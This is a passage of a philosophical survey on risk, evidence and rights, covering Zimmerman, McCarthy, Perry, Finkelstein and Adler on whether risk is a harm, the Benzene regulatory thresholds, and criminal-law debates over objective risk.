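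Zimmerman replies that White deserves help just as much as Plum does, and that Mustard is just as innocent as Plum. Littlejohn answers the point about White by imagining that Mustard had poisoned Plum on purpose. White would still deserve help as much as Plum, but nobody would deny that Mustard owed Plum more. So the fact that White is equally deserving can't show that Mustard owes Plum nothing extra.

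Even Zimmerman lets an unknown fact affect a right in one case. If the book has arrived but the borrower has good evidence that it has not, Zimmerman thinks that the borrower ought to send a replacement but that the lender no longer has a right to it. A revolver's empty chamber does not cancel the sleeper's right in the same way. The best explanation seems to be that the lender already has what she had an interest in, whereas the sleeper's interest in staying alive is as strong as ever when the shooter pulls the trigger.

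### McCarthy's right against risk

McCarthy also thinks that people have rights against risk, but he starts from what rights are supposed to explain. He argues that the usual objection, that such a right would forbid driving, cooking and most of ordinary life, wrongly assumes that rights are absolute. Suppose you are away and I need a little of your drug to save my life. I may take it, but I owe you compensation afterwards, which suggests that I permissibly infringed your right. Following Thomson, he holds that infringing a right is permissible if it does enough good compared with the burden on the right's holder.

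The burden of a risk is the harm discounted by its probability, as in the calculation for Thomson's log. The greater the burden, the more good is needed to justify the risk. Very little is needed to justify an ordinary drive, speeding may be justified only when a passenger is critically injured, and in normal circumstances nothing would justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation.

One awkward case compares a Sunday drive that exposes Jones to a one in a million risk of death with a game of Russian roulette played on him with one bullet and a million chambers. The burdens are equal, and the player may enjoy the game as much as the driver enjoys the drive, but many people would condemn only the game. McCarthy suggests that they are responding to the player's intentions, and that his theory could count these as well as the size of the risk.

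McCarthy assumes throughout that an act's expected consequences, not its actual ones, bear on whether it is permissible. So if two acts impose the same risk and differ only in that one happens to injure somebody, either both are permissible or neither is. He admits that there is a lot to be said for the view that actual consequences matter, but his theory depends on the assumption. If the probabilities came from all the facts, including the outcome, each would be 0 or 1 and there would be nothing to discount.

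The assumption also leads him to deny that people have a separate right against being harmed. To harm someone knowingly is to impose a risk with a probability of 1, so the right against risk already covers it. If people had both rights, an injured person could demand compensation twice.

But if imposing a risk infringes a right, it seems every driver should pay every pedestrian. McCarthy's answer is that a guarantee can compensate as well as a payment can. Suppose I expose you to a probability *p* of losing *H*. I could pay you *pH* at once, or promise to pay you *H* if you suffer the loss. The promise is also worth *pH* to you on average. It usually costs less to carry out, and nobody has to know what *p* was, so it does not matter whose probability we use. This method works less well for death, since no later payment can compensate the person who died.

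It also improves on Zimmerman's treatment of Mustard. If Mustard's evidence left even a tiny probability that the mushrooms were poisonous, he imposed a tiny risk on Plum. McCarthy can say that cooking the dinner was permissible and that Mustard still has to compensate for the harm it caused.

### When an adviser knows more

Suppose a colleague knows that drug A is the cure and tells Jill that she ought to give it. Littlejohn thinks this advice is true even if the colleague expects Jill to ignore it. But Jill's earlier statement that she ought to give drug B also seemed true. If she and the colleague meant different things by "ought", they would not be disagreeing, yet it seems to both of them that they are. Thomson's imagined warning to the man at the light switch raises the same problem.

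Zimmerman can say that the advice changes Jill's evidence. Once a trustworthy colleague has spoken, drug A has an expected value close to 50, so Jill now ought to give it. But bad advice would change her evidence in the same way. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a trusted guru who knows that one of two options will be disastrous. If the guru perversely recommends that option, it becomes the best prospect on the listener's new evidence, and the recommendation becomes true. Zimmerman could reply that the guru acts wickedly, given what the guru knows. That explains what is wrong with giving the advice, but one would also like to call the advice false.

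What Jill ought to do before anyone speaks depends on which evidence counts. She ought to give drug B if only the evidence she possesses counts, but perhaps drug A if the evidence available to her counts too and the colleague is in the next room, happy to answer questions. A third possibility is that she should consider whether more evidence is worth gathering. Knowing which drug is the cure would raise the value of her best option from 40 to 50, so she ought to find out first if doing so loses less than 10 units of value, for instance through delay. Similarly, the rescuers could save at most one more life by finding the miners, and should not search if the search would probably lose more than that.

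Zimmerman agrees that people can have duties to gather evidence but denies that a past failure to do so changes what they ought to do now. On his view, a doctor who should have checked for roadworks before leaving still ought to take the 30-minute road at the fork. Kiesewetter (2018), in *What kind of perspectivism?*, accepts that obligations depend on the agent's epistemic circumstances but objects to tying them to the agent's present evidence.

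Even "evidence possessed" is ambiguous, because people often fail to work out what their evidence supports. In an example of Littlejohn's, a doctor can give a patient drug B, worth 40. The doctor's old statistics professor has two other drugs, one worth 80 and the other −200, and will say which is the good one if the doctor solves a problem. The doctor must work out how likely it is that a defective widget came from Betaville, given that 40% of the widgets in a batch come from Alphatown, where 3% are defective, and 60% come from Betaville, where 6% are. If the doctor gets it wrong, the professor will toss a mental coin to decide whether to tell the truth.

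The doctor answers 75%, which is correct:

(0.6 × 0.06) ÷ (0.6 × 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.03) = 0.036 ÷ 0.048 = 0.75.

The professor then names a drug. The doctor's evidence settles that this drug is the cure, because the evidence includes everything needed to check the sum. But suppose the doctor is bad at sums and only 60% confident of the answer. The professor's word is then 80% reliable, and the drug has an expected value of (0.8 × 80) − (0.2 × 200) = 24. It would be sensible to give drug B instead, although the doctor can know that one of the other drugs is the best prospect on the total evidence. This case has the same structure as Jackson's, but is used against Zimmerman. In the 2017 dissertation *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, Spelman argues more generally that the reasons for giving up the fact-relative view also count against the evidence-relative view.

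Holly Smith published a similar problem in 2011, and Zimmerman changed his view in response. By 2014 he counted only the evidence an agent has actually used, so the relevant probabilities are the agent's own justified credences. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes how this change affects rights. Suppose the defence has refuted the case against an innocent defendant, but unconscious racial bias leads the jury to misjudge the evidence. On the earlier view, the defendant has a right to acquittal because the jury's evidence favours it. On the revised view, whether he has that right depends on what would be best given the jurors' remaining credences once their irrational ones are set aside. Similarly, a borrower who completely forgets promising to return a book may thereby end the lender's right to it.

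These results are hard to believe. The reviewer adds that conscientious people investigate to discover what they *already* ought to do, whereas on Zimmerman's view their inquiries mostly change their obligations. An account based on the total evidence avoids the jury problem, but its defenders then have to explain why a doctor who can't do the sum should give drug B.

### The attacker with the empty gun

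A man aims a pistol at a woman, intending to kill her. She can stop him from pulling the trigger only by breaking his arm. Both have good evidence that the pistol is loaded. It is actually empty, but nobody knows that.

If all the facts decide, including what would have happened next, the woman's blow prevented only a click. Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, writes that people can lose the protection of their right to life when killing them is necessary and proportionate to avert an unjustified threat for which they are sufficiently responsible. If the same condition applies to breaking someone's arm, and the facts determine whether there was a threat, then the man kept his right and she wronged him, though blamelessly. Even Thomson's method of counting bullets and chambers to measure the risk in Russian roulette gives zero here. Yet few people would accept that the man has a grievance.

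Those who think the facts decide can reply that the man's murderous intention is itself a fact. Graham sets aside how things seem to the agent, but when he judges the woman's act, the agent would be the woman, so the man's state of mind still counts. Perhaps the man lost his claim by trying to kill her. But if we judge the man's own act by the same standard, his beliefs no longer count. Pulling the trigger would have done no damage, so it is unclear what he was doing wrong.

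Lazar's account suggests a way to avoid this. He describes a demolition worker, Allie, who blows up a building and kills a man inside. He thinks her act is objectively worse if she thought there was an 80% chance that someone was inside than if she thought the chance was 1%, because it shows more disrespect and leaves the victim's safety more to luck. If an agent's probabilities can count among the facts, the man with the pistol may have acted wrongly on the facts. But this makes the verdict depend on his credences, which the view was supposed to leave out.

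Zimmerman's view permits the blow because it offered the best prospect on the woman's evidence. She had no obligation to the man to hold back, so he had no right that she do so. The difficulty is that Zimmerman must also conclude that she would not wrong an innocent actor rehearsing with a prop, if she had equally good but misleading evidence that he was about to shoot her. If permissibility depended on her beliefs instead of her evidence, she would even be permitted to break the arm of a man holding a telephone, provided she sincerely took it for a gun.

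McCarthy's rule for self-defence can separate the attacker from the actor. He holds that people may use proportionate force if it is necessary to stop someone from impermissibly infringing another person's rights, including the right against risk. Whether the rule applies depends on whose probability measures the risk that the man imposes:

| Source of the probability that the gun fires | Attacker with the empty gun | Actor with the prop |
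|---|---|---|
| All the facts | Zero, so the rule does not permit force | Zero, so the rule does not permit force |
| The woman's evidence | High, so the rule permits force | High, so the rule permits force |
| The man's own evidence | High, so the rule permits force | Zero, so the rule does not permit force |

Only the man's own evidence gives the verdicts that most people would want. The woman may still act permissibly in striking the actor, because McCarthy judges permissibility by expected consequences, and on her evidence the expected consequences of striking him are good. She would then infringe the actor's right permissibly, as I did when I took your drug, and might owe him compensation for the arm. But McCarthy's duty to compensate holds only other things being equal, and he suggests that there may be an exception for people who are reasonably unaware that they are infringing a right.

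## Whether a frequency can be bad for one person (1995–2003)

On McCarthy's view, a driver owes pedestrians something even if nobody gets hurt. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry 2023) documents that courts and scholars often say tort law also requires harm (this Perry is not the legal philosopher Stephen Perry). So if a factory leaks a toxin and most of the people who breathe it never fall ill, a lawyer who wants compensation for all of them has to show that the exposure itself harmed them.

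There are practical reasons to want such an argument. In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta imagine a defendant who carelessly exposes people to a carcinogen, raising each person's probability of cancer from 10% to 15%. About 150 of every 1,000 people exposed will get cancer, about 50 of them because of the carcinogen. Each patient can show only a one in three probability that the defendant caused the illness, and civil courts usually require it to be more likely than not, so all 150 could lose in court.

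They also discuss a case of McCarthy's in which scientists accidentally expose Jones, a hospital visitor, to radiation that slightly increases her probability of getting an incurable cancer. If the court waits to see whether she gets it, it may have to compensate a dying woman, for whom no sum is enough. If it acts at once, it can award the amount she would have accepted beforehand to run the risk. Both difficulties would shrink if the risk were itself the loss, because everyone exposed would have suffered it immediately.

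### Perry's argument

In "Risk, Harm, and Responsibility" (1995), Stephen Perry considered what kind of probability could be a loss of this sort. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.25 that an act will injure someone but, unknown to everyone, the objective probability is zero. As Handfield and Pisciotta explain, Perry thinks we would say that it was reasonable to believe there was a risk, but that there wasn't one. It is then hard to see what the supposed victim lost. So if any risk is a harm, in the sense of a setback to someone's interests, it should be an objective risk, which Perry takes to be a relative frequency.

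The difficulty is that everyone belongs to many reference classes. Suppose 10,000 workers at a plant breathe in a vapour that is the only cause of a rare, fatal cancer, and 40 of them die of it over the following decades. One worker, Ana, has never smoked and carries a gene variant that slows her body's breakdown of the vapour.

| True description of Ana | Workers who fit it | Deaths among them | Death rate |
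|---|---|---|---|
| Worker at the plant | 10,000 | 40 | 1 in 250 |
| Worker who has never smoked | 6,000 | 3 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Worker with the gene variant | 500 | 10 | 1 in 50 |

All three descriptions are true, but if Ana sues the company for the risk, her lawyer will cite a figure 40 times higher than the one the company's lawyer cites.

One could combine the descriptions. Suppose 300 of the workers have the variant and have never smoked, and two of them died, a rate of 1 in 150. That seems a better figure for Ana than any in the table, but it ignores her age, where she stood and how well the ventilation worked during her shifts. Adding each of these facts would shrink the class and probably change the rate.

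Perry later wrote that the only class that could plausibly be the correct one is the narrowest, defined by every causally relevant fact. Matthew Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, quotes the passage and accepts its reasoning. If determinism is true, two workers who are alike in every causally relevant respect cannot have different fates, because the same causes would then have different effects. Either everyone in that class dies of the cancer or nobody does, so the frequency is 1 or 0.

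The 300 workers show where the intermediate figure came from. Two of them belong to classes with a frequency of 1, and the other 298 to classes with a frequency of 0. The average is

(2 × 1 + 298 × 0) ÷ 300 = 1/150.

The rate of 1 in 150 was an average over people whose own rates were all 0 or 1. With full information, we could likewise sort the whole workforce on the day of the exposure into 40 people who will die and 9,960 who will not. The 40 lose years of life. Perry argues that the others lose nothing, and so risk is not a separate loss that anyone suffers.

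We would need a reason to insist on a wider class, such as all the workers at the plant. Perry says there is "nothing magical" about the classes people use in practice. They generally choose the narrowest class for which current knowledge provides a reasonably accurate frequency. If Ana's loss depended on that choice, it would depend on the progress of science. Before anyone discovered the gene variant, the narrowest available class might have been the workers who had never smoked, which would put her risk at 1 in 2,000. The discovery would raise it to 1 in 150, although nothing had happened to Ana. Whether something has set back her interests should not depend on how much geneticists know. Perry had rejected evidence-based probabilities for much the same reason.

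The weakest part of the argument is its reliance on determinism. If the cancer starts with a truly random event in a single cell, some workers may get it while others who are alike in every relevant respect do not, and the rate in the narrowest class could lie between 0 and 1. Adler replies that it would still be hard to see why such a frequency was itself bad for anyone. That may be right, but it is a further claim about welfare that sorting the workers does not establish. An objective risk might also be a chance instead of a frequency, if chances between 0 and 1 are compatible with determinism. Handfield and Pisciotta think that an argument like Perry's would work against other kinds of objective probability, but they do not give one.

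Perry deliberately left out the premise that the law should compensate only for harm. Without it, he could not conclude that negligence law should never make people pay for imposing a risk, and he did not. Handfield and Pisciotta reject that premise. They accept that the risk to Ana is not a harm but say that imposing it can still wrong her. They also think the probability relevant to wronging depends on evidence. On their view, the company could owe Ana something even if she was always going to stay healthy.

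### Finkelstein's reply

In *Is Risk a Harm?*, the legal theorist Claire Finkelstein (2003) argued that a risk can itself be a harm, in Feinberg's sense of a setback to interests. Under her Risk Harm Thesis, exposing people to a risk of harm reduces their welfare even if the harm never occurs. Like Perry, she counts only objective risks and measures them by relative frequency.

In one of Finkelstein's examples, which Adler quotes, you regularly fly with an airline without knowing that it neglects its planes. On one trip, one of the plane's two engines stops in mid-air, but the plane lands safely and you find out only after you get off. Finkelstein finds it plausible that the flight harmed you, because you were worse off than passengers on planes without defects. In her view, the harm does not "evaporate the moment it is clear no outcome harm will result".

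Her explanation is that people have an interest in avoiding risk, as their preferences show. Few people would knowingly board the neglected plane if a well-maintained one was leaving from the next gate at the same price, and many would pay extra to switch. If your interest is in avoiding the risk as well as the crash, the flight set that interest back even though you landed safely.

This gives Finkelstein an answer to Perry. According to an essay in *Lex Loci 2013* (2013), she argues that his scenario matters only if injuries and other bad outcomes are the only harms that call for compensation. The reply has some force, because sorting the workers by whether they will die of cancer shows which of them will lose their lives, but not that the other 9,960 keep everything they have an interest in. Someone who already believes that risk is a separate harm has no reason to accept that full information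 would divide the workers into only the dying and the unaffected.

Finkelstein still needs a figure for the risk. Suppose that twin-engined planes that lose an engine in mid-air crash once in 1,000 flights, but only once in 50,000 if the weather is clear and the pilot has practised landing on one engine. Your flight belonged to both classes. If determinism is true, it also belonged to a class defined by every relevant fact, in which no plane crashes. Finkelstein has to explain why your interest was in avoiding one of the first two frequencies when the frequency in the third class was zero. Passengers care about different things, so appealing to the class they care about would not pick out a single one. For example, someone who knew about the pilot's training would care less about the engine.

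The evidence from preferences is also ambiguous. When people choose between two planes, they don't know whether either will crash. Someone who wanted only to arrive alive would choose the well-maintained plane and might pay extra for it, so the choice does not show that people want to avoid risk for its own sake. Finkelstein's passenger also finds out about the engine after landing and may well be shaken by the news. To consider the risk apart from that distress, we have to imagine a passenger who never finds out, and it is less compelling to claim that the flight made this person's life worse.

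Rowe later argued that risk is not a harm even when it is understood objectively. In *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, Stefánsson concedes that Rowe's objections work against frequencies in a deterministic world, but uses a different account of objective probability to defend the claim that risk can itself be a harm. Zhou still defends a view based on preferences, arguing in *Undesirably risky affairs* that unwanted risks can harm people, but admits that this view is widely unpopular.

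### Adler on welfare

Adler, an American legal scholar, separates risk as a frequency from risk as someone's credence, and argues that only the second can make a person's life go worse. In *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, he imagines two versions of the life of a woman, Abby. In both, she is born on the same day, dies on the same day, and has the same experiences, friends and achievements. The only difference is that in one version she belongs to reference classes with higher death rates. Adler sees no reason why that alone would lead her to prefer the other version.

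Adler reaches the same result from the main theories of well-being. A frequency cannot matter on theories that count only experiences, because it is not part of anyone's experience (although a belief about it may be). Other theories hold that certain things, such as achievement, are good for people whatever they feel. He thinks such a theory would have no reason to use any reference class except the narrowest. If determinism is true, the frequency in that class is either 0 or 1, and when it is 1, the loss is simply the person's death.

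Preference theories are more favourable to Finkelstein. If Abby preferred the version with lower death rates, and would still prefer it when thinking clearly and fully informed, a preference theory could count the frequency as bad for her. Adler accepts this but calls such preferences idiosyncratic and thinks policymakers can ignore them. The claim that they are idiosyncratic is partly about psychology, and he supports it by asking what could motivate Abby rather than by citing studies of what people prefer. Still, unlike the choice between two planes, Abby's case isolates the preference that Finkelstein needs.

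An earlier case supports the idea that welfare depends on how things turn out. In *Risk, Death, and Time*, Adler describes Eric, who is about to cross a bridge that will collapse under him. The bridge looks sound, other people are walking on it, and it would be silly to hire an engineer to inspect it, so Eric's decision to cross is rational. Yet a bystander who knew the bridge would collapse and cared about Eric would go to considerable trouble to stop him, even abandoning a profitable deal to reach him in time. Adler concludes that whether a choice is rational depends on probabilities, while whether it benefits the person depends on what happens.

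Finkelstein could accept everything Adler says about Eric. The case shows that dying is bad for Eric however sensible his choice was, but not that death is the only thing that could be bad for him. Adler has a better argument, starting from the idea that a rational person chooses by expected value. Suppose an exposure gives you a 1% probability of losing 100 units of welfare, an expected loss of one unit. If you also lost one unit in every outcome, merely because the exposure was risky, your total expected loss would be two units. Giving up one unit to avoid the exposure would then leave you one unit better off in expectation. To avoid counting the same danger twice, Finkelstein would need evidence that people value safety more highly than the possible injuries can explain.

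Adler still thinks risk matters when people choose what to do, because an act that makes someone's early death more probable gives that person worse prospects. Ana's employer therefore has reason to consider the vapour. Adler denies only that the frequency is an additional bad thing in the lives of those who escape.

Unlike frequencies, credences can be part of the lives of the people concerned. Adler describes two ways they can make a life worse. One is fear, when a person believes that something may kill them and feels terrible. The other is an affront to dignity, as when someone who despises a man plays Russian roulette on him behind his back. That affront depends on what the player believes about the danger, as well as on the player's contempt.

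Suppose people in one town drink slightly contaminated water for years and never find out, while a false report convinces people in another town that their clean water is poisonous. On Adler's view, those in the first town who stay healthy have lost nothing, unless perhaps the water company knew about the contamination and despised its customers. People in the second town have lost their peace of mind, although the frequency of poisoning there is zero. Since people who suffer a pure risk are unaware of it, fear cannot make it bad for them. Only an affront to their dignity could, and many risks involve no contempt. If the company that exposed Ana was merely careless, then on Adler's account she may have nothing to claim for.

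### The Benzene decision

Regulators in the United States nonetheless rely heavily on frequencies. Benzene, a chemical found in petrol, can cause leukaemia. In the 1970s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tried to lower the limit for benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. The US Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980 because the agency had not first shown that workers faced a significant risk under the old one. The leading opinion did not define "significant", but it gave two examples. A one in a billion probability of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand probability of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour to be significant.

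Adler's *Against "Individual Risk"* (2005) describes the thresholds that agencies came to use. OSHA has generally treated a workplace carcinogen as significant if it creates a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for any worker. The Environmental Protection Agency lists a carcinogenic substance as hazardous waste if dumping it without controls would create a risk above 1 in 10,000 for highly exposed people. The Food and Drug Administration has traditionally used a threshold of 1 in a million for some carcinogens in food.

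In 2003 Adler argued that the Benzene decision had encouraged agencies to set how strictly they regulate a toxin by the frequency of death it causes, and that they should stop because the practice has no moral basis. If a frequency is not bad for anyone, a regulation benefits people by preventing deaths, injuries and fears, not by reducing the frequency itself.

Applying the thresholds also raises the problem of choosing a reference class. They apply to a particular person, often the one with the greatest exposure, but Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, points out that regulators identify this person by exposure, not by name. Regulators still have to decide whether to count facts such as age and sex. In Ana's case, the rate for workers who have never smoked is below OSHA's threshold, while the rate for workers with the gene variant is 20 times above it. To make the threshold protect Ana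 in particular, a regulator would have to choose which description of her to use.

Adler's other objection to the thresholds concerns the number of people exposed. He compares three hazards, each of which gives everyone exposed a one in a million risk of death. If the deaths are independent, the results are as follows.

| Hazard | People exposed | Expected deaths | Probability of at least one death |
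|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated waste dump | 10,000 | 0.01 | about 1% |
| Workplace toxin | 1 million | 1 | about 63% |
| Chemical in drinking water | 100 million | 100 | almost 100% |

A threshold for individual risk treats all three alike, although the third will probably kill about 100 people and the first will probably kill nobody. This is a serious objection to the thresholds but not to using frequencies, because a regulator who used credences and looked at only one person at a time would make the same mistake.

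Uncertainty about the science provides a better reason for using credences. Suppose one model of a chemical predicts that it will kill 1 in 10,000 of the people exposed, while another predicts that such a small dose is harmless. If the regulator is 20% confident in the first model and 80% confident in the second, each person's probability of death is

(0.2 × 1/10,000) + (0.8 × 0) = 1/50,000.

For a million people, the expected number of deaths is 20. The actual death rate may be close to 1 in 10,000 or it may be zero, but the regulator has to decide without knowing which. Adler finds it plausible that regulators should combine models in this way, and notes that the leading American health and safety agencies have generally resisted it.

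The calculation depends on the regulator's confidence in each model. A manufacturer who was only 1% confident in the first model would expect one death instead of 20. Death rates, by contrast, are public, so both sides can check them. Under Adler's proposal, these records still matter because people often base their credences on them, but someone has to decide whose credences to use. Agencies may prefer frequencies partly because they seem to avoid that decision. Regulators who use frequencies have to choose a reference class instead, as Ana's three death rates show.

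Adler extended his conclusion to the law, arguing that creating a risk in the frequency sense should be neither a tort nor a crime, at least if people should be liable only for harm, meaning a setback to someone's welfare. *Unrealized Torts* (2002) rejects claims for risk alone on different grounds. It argues that negligence law imposes duties to take care not to cause actual injuries, and no separate duties to avoid creating risks. This argument does not depend on determinism or any theory of welfare, but it concerns only the duties negligence law already contains, so a legislature could still create new ones.

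In criminal law, Adler's condition about harm is much harder to take for granted. The police can arrest Beth, the drunk driver who narrowly missed Adam, although she injured nobody. Anyone who thinks crimes must set back someone's welfare has to justify her arrest by something other than a frequency. Others can drop the requirement of harm and say she deserves punishment for taking the risk, but they have to say which probability makes her driving risky.

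## The argument in criminal law that no risk is objective (1993–2020)

Criminal courts often say that they judge a defendant's conduct by the actual probability of harm, whatever the defendant thought it was. In California, two large Presa Canario dogs in Marjorie Knoller's care mauled a neighbour to death, and a jury convicted her of murder. She had not meant to kill anyone, but Californian law also allows a murder conviction if there was "implied malice". The state's Supreme Court held in 2007 that implied malice has an objective component, a high probability of causing death. Knoller's claim that she had no idea the dog would ever do such a thing could not settle whether it was present.

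In the same year, the highest criminal court in Texas decided the case of Sharan Ann Williams. She had left her two children with her boyfriend, who often used candles for light in a house without utilities, and both children died in a fire. A jury found her reckless, but the court ordered an acquittal because her conduct, viewed objectively, had not involved an extreme degree of risk. Williams seems to have thought she had done something wrong, since she lied to the children's father about where they were and told the police she should have brought them home.

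In *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing*, Johnson (2011) discusses both cases and explains why many criminal law theorists think the probability these courts asked for does not exist.

### Why the probability comes out as 0 or 1

In a Pennsylvania case from 1946, a young man called Malone put one bullet in a five-chamber revolver, aimed it at his friend Long and pulled the trigger three times. The third pull killed Long. The court upheld Malone's murder conviction and put the probability of such an outcome at 60% or more. That is the right figure for the three pulls together:

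1 − (4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3) = 3/5.

But Johnson points out that Malone made three separate decisions, unless he had committed himself to all three in advance. Each decision had its own probability, and that probability depends on which facts we use.

| Facts used | First pull | Second pull | Third pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bullet, five chambers, and no shot so far | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| All the facts, including the bullet's position | 0 | 0 | 1 |

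If events on the scale of a dog are deterministic, the attack by Knoller's dogs shows that the conditions beforehand made it inevitable, even though nobody can reconstruct what was happening in the dogs' brains. If the dogs had walked past the neighbour, that would likewise show that they were never going to attack. So a jury can work out, without having the knowledge of Laplace's all-knowing intelligence, that this intelligence would assign a probability of 1 if the harm happened and 0 if it did not.

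Several theorists have argued that no risk is objective. Kenneth Simons wrote in 1996 that, in the objective sense, a person creates a "risk" of either zero or one. Hurd and Moore (2002), in *Negligence in the Air*, write that for God there are no risks, only certainties. Robinson (2003), in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, agrees that an omniscient observer would see no risk even before the event. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan, with Stephen Morse, conclude in *Crime and Culpability* (2009) that objective risk of this kind is an illusion. The idea goes back at least to the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1881 that a bullet that misses could no more have hit its target than a thief could pick an empty pocket.

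The argument is strongest in Malone's case, because the bullet was already in the third chamber. In Knoller's case it depends on determinism, as Perry's argument about frequencies did. The theorists usually set quantum events aside because they think such events rarely affect anything as large as a dog.

If the law did use all the facts, it could not do what courts want it to. A careful driver who killed a child would have imposed a risk of 1, just like a drunk driver who killed one. Nobody could commit an offence of endangerment without hurting someone, because every harmless act would have carried no risk. The same problem arises with police searches. American police usually need "probable cause" to search a car, but if all the facts counted, any drugs in the boot would supply it, and every successful search would be lawful.

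### Why the reasonable person does not settle which facts count

The alternative is to use only some of the facts, but then someone has to choose which ones. Hurd and Moore say that any legal standard based on risk must specify a vantage point, and suggest that the reasonable person may serve this purpose in negligence law. Simons, in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, names the risk that a reasonable person in the agent's position would perceive as the logical alternative to objective risk. Robinson mentions two possible vantage points, that of an observer who knows everything a human being can know and that of a reasonable person who sees the surroundings and what has happened so far.

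Alexander had argued in 1993 that a reasonable person cannot do this job, calling the device "indeterminate through and through". If a reasonable person knows what most people know about Presa Canarios, a survey could establish what that is, but the result would not show whether Knoller acted wrongly. If a reasonable person knows what people *ought* to know, there seems to be no general answer, since people have such different experiences. A reasonable person who knows only that the dogs are large will think a fatal attack unlikely. One who has also read the vet's warning about them will think it more likely, and one who knew the state of their brains that morning would be certain of it.

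The objection is to using an imaginary reasonable person to decide which facts go into the probability. Courts can use the reasonable person for other purposes without this difficulty, such as asking what that person would do on learning that a dog had repeatedly threatened people.

Alexander and Ferzan therefore argue that risk is illusory if measured by all the facts, and arbitrary if measured by only some of them, unless those are the facts as the agent saw them. The claim about arbitrariness is weaker. The facts about the dogs don't determine whose information to use, but the law's purpose in measuring risk might give us a reason to choose one person's information over another's.

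Robinson accepts that an omniscient observer would see no risk but still thinks the law can measure risk objectively. He imagines a school where the speed limit is 30 miles per hour when the children are outside and 50 when they are in class. If 1,000 drivers pass the playground at 50 while the children are out, we can expect more injuries than if 1,000 pass at 30. Robinson considers this increase a fact about the world. He thinks a driver who drives at 50 in the mistaken belief that the children are outside creates no prohibited risk, and should be guilty of an attempt at most.

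This runs into the reference class problem. Robinson's figure depends on whether the children are outside, but not on whether any of them is about to run into the road. If it depended on that too, the frequency would again be 0 or 1 for each driver. Thomson had the same problem when she considered the wiring in her neighbour's house but not where the neighbour was standing.

### Counting only what the agent believed

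We can compare the other replies by applying them to a single case. Owen takes a cartridge from a box marked as live ammunition, loads his pistol, aims at a tent and pulls the trigger without checking whether anyone is inside. A camper is asleep in it. The cartridge is the one dummy that the factory put in the box by mistake, so the pistol only clicks, and the camper never finds out. Owen was sure the cartridge was live and reasonably thought that a shot at the tent had a 10% probability of killing someone, but given all the facts, the probability was 0.

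Alexander, Ferzan and Morse would use Owen's own estimate of 10%. They want to replace every category of crime with one rule, which forbids taking risks that are too great for the good a person is trying to do. The rule uses the person's own estimate of the risk. Owen had no good reason to fire, so on their view he is as culpable as if he had killed the camper. He made the same choice as a man with a live round would have made, and the only difference between them is the factory's mistake.

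This reply avoids the 0-or-1 problem, since Owen's degree of belief was a real feature of his mind when he fired. But it makes his own estimate decisive even when it is foolish. If he had been sure, for no reason, that his shots always miss, he would not have been reckless. Alexander, Ferzan and Morse accept such results. Simons reports that they would not punish a driver who speeds round a blind curve while confidently believing that he can stop in time. They would also have to acquit Knoller if she truly saw no danger.

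Even the agent's beliefs may not give a single figure. Johnson describes a driver who overtakes on a blind curve and thinks it very unlikely that she will meet another car. But she also knows that she usually meets about 20 cars in her ten minutes on this road, and that overtaking will take 20 seconds. On average, she would meet two-thirds of a car in that time, and if the cars come at random, the probability of meeting at least one is

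1 − e^(−2/3) ≈ 0.49.

She believes the danger is remote, but she also believes facts that imply it is about one in two. Defenders of the view can say that only her belief about the outcome counts, but then what she knows about the traffic has no effect on her guilt.

Simons, who calls himself a friendly critic, adds that many people bent on harming someone form no specific beliefs about the odds and have, at most, a vague idea that they will probably succeed. He also doubts that culpability follows the agent's estimate as closely as the theory requires. In his example, Kim and Larry each want to kill someone. Larry fires point blank, while Kim fires her only bullet from across the room because it is more exciting, and thinks she has a 30% chance of success. Simons finds it hard to believe that her low estimate makes her much less culpable than Larry.

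Alexander, Ferzan and Morse let the agent's beliefs determine the size of the risk, but not whether the agent's reasons justified it. Otherwise, people who cared so little for others that they thought any risk was justified would be innocent. A jury therefore has to judge how much weight the reasons deserve, which also involves a standard about as vague as the reasonable person standard that the three writers object to.

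### Defining wrongdoing without risk

Heidi Hurd proposed in 1996 that the test of wrongdoing should be whether someone has performed what she calls a causally complex action, such as killing someone, rather than whether they have imposed a risk. On this view, Owen did nothing wrong because he injured nobody, although he may still be culpable for firing. If the round had been live and had killed the camper, he would have acted wrongly. So would a careful driver who killed a pedestrian without being at fault, like the man at the light switch in Thomson's case.

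Hurd and Moore discuss the objection that people can't follow a rule against causing harm because they often can't know in advance what their acts will cause. They use a famous American case in which railway employees helped a passenger board a moving train and dislodged a package of fireworks. It exploded, and Helen Palsgraf, a woman further along the platform, was injured. They argue that the employees could already have had a duty not to help the passenger, even though the event that made helping wrong came later. This duty would have been no harder to know about than a duty not to impose risks, because in either case an employee would have to estimate how likely the act was to hurt someone.

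That answers the objection, but Hurd still needs probabilities. She can say that Owen did no wrong without mentioning probability, but to explain why he was culpable, she needs to say how likely he thought, or should have thought, he was to kill someone. The question of whose probability counts is now about blame instead of wrongdoing. Her view also fits badly with endangerment offences, which forbid creating the danger itself.

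### Asking how easily the harm could have happened

Westen (2011), in *The Ontological Problem of Risk and Endangerment in Criminal Law*, tries to defend those offences without relying on probability. He agrees that probabilities cannot explain laws that punish people for creating risks that exist apart from anyone's state of mind, at least when it is clear by the time of the trial that the harm did not happen. He would replace probability with a counterfactual judgment about what would have happened if the facts had been slightly different.

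The jury asks how easily it can imagine the conditions under which the conduct would have done harm. In Owen's case this is quite easy, because the pistol would have fired if he had taken the next cartridge from the box. The jury can therefore say that he endangered the camper, even though it knows that the round was a dummy. Suppose instead that the factory had made only dummies and mislabeled every box. The jury would have to imagine a much larger change, and might decide that the camper was never in danger. Owen's evidence and beliefs could be the same in both cases.

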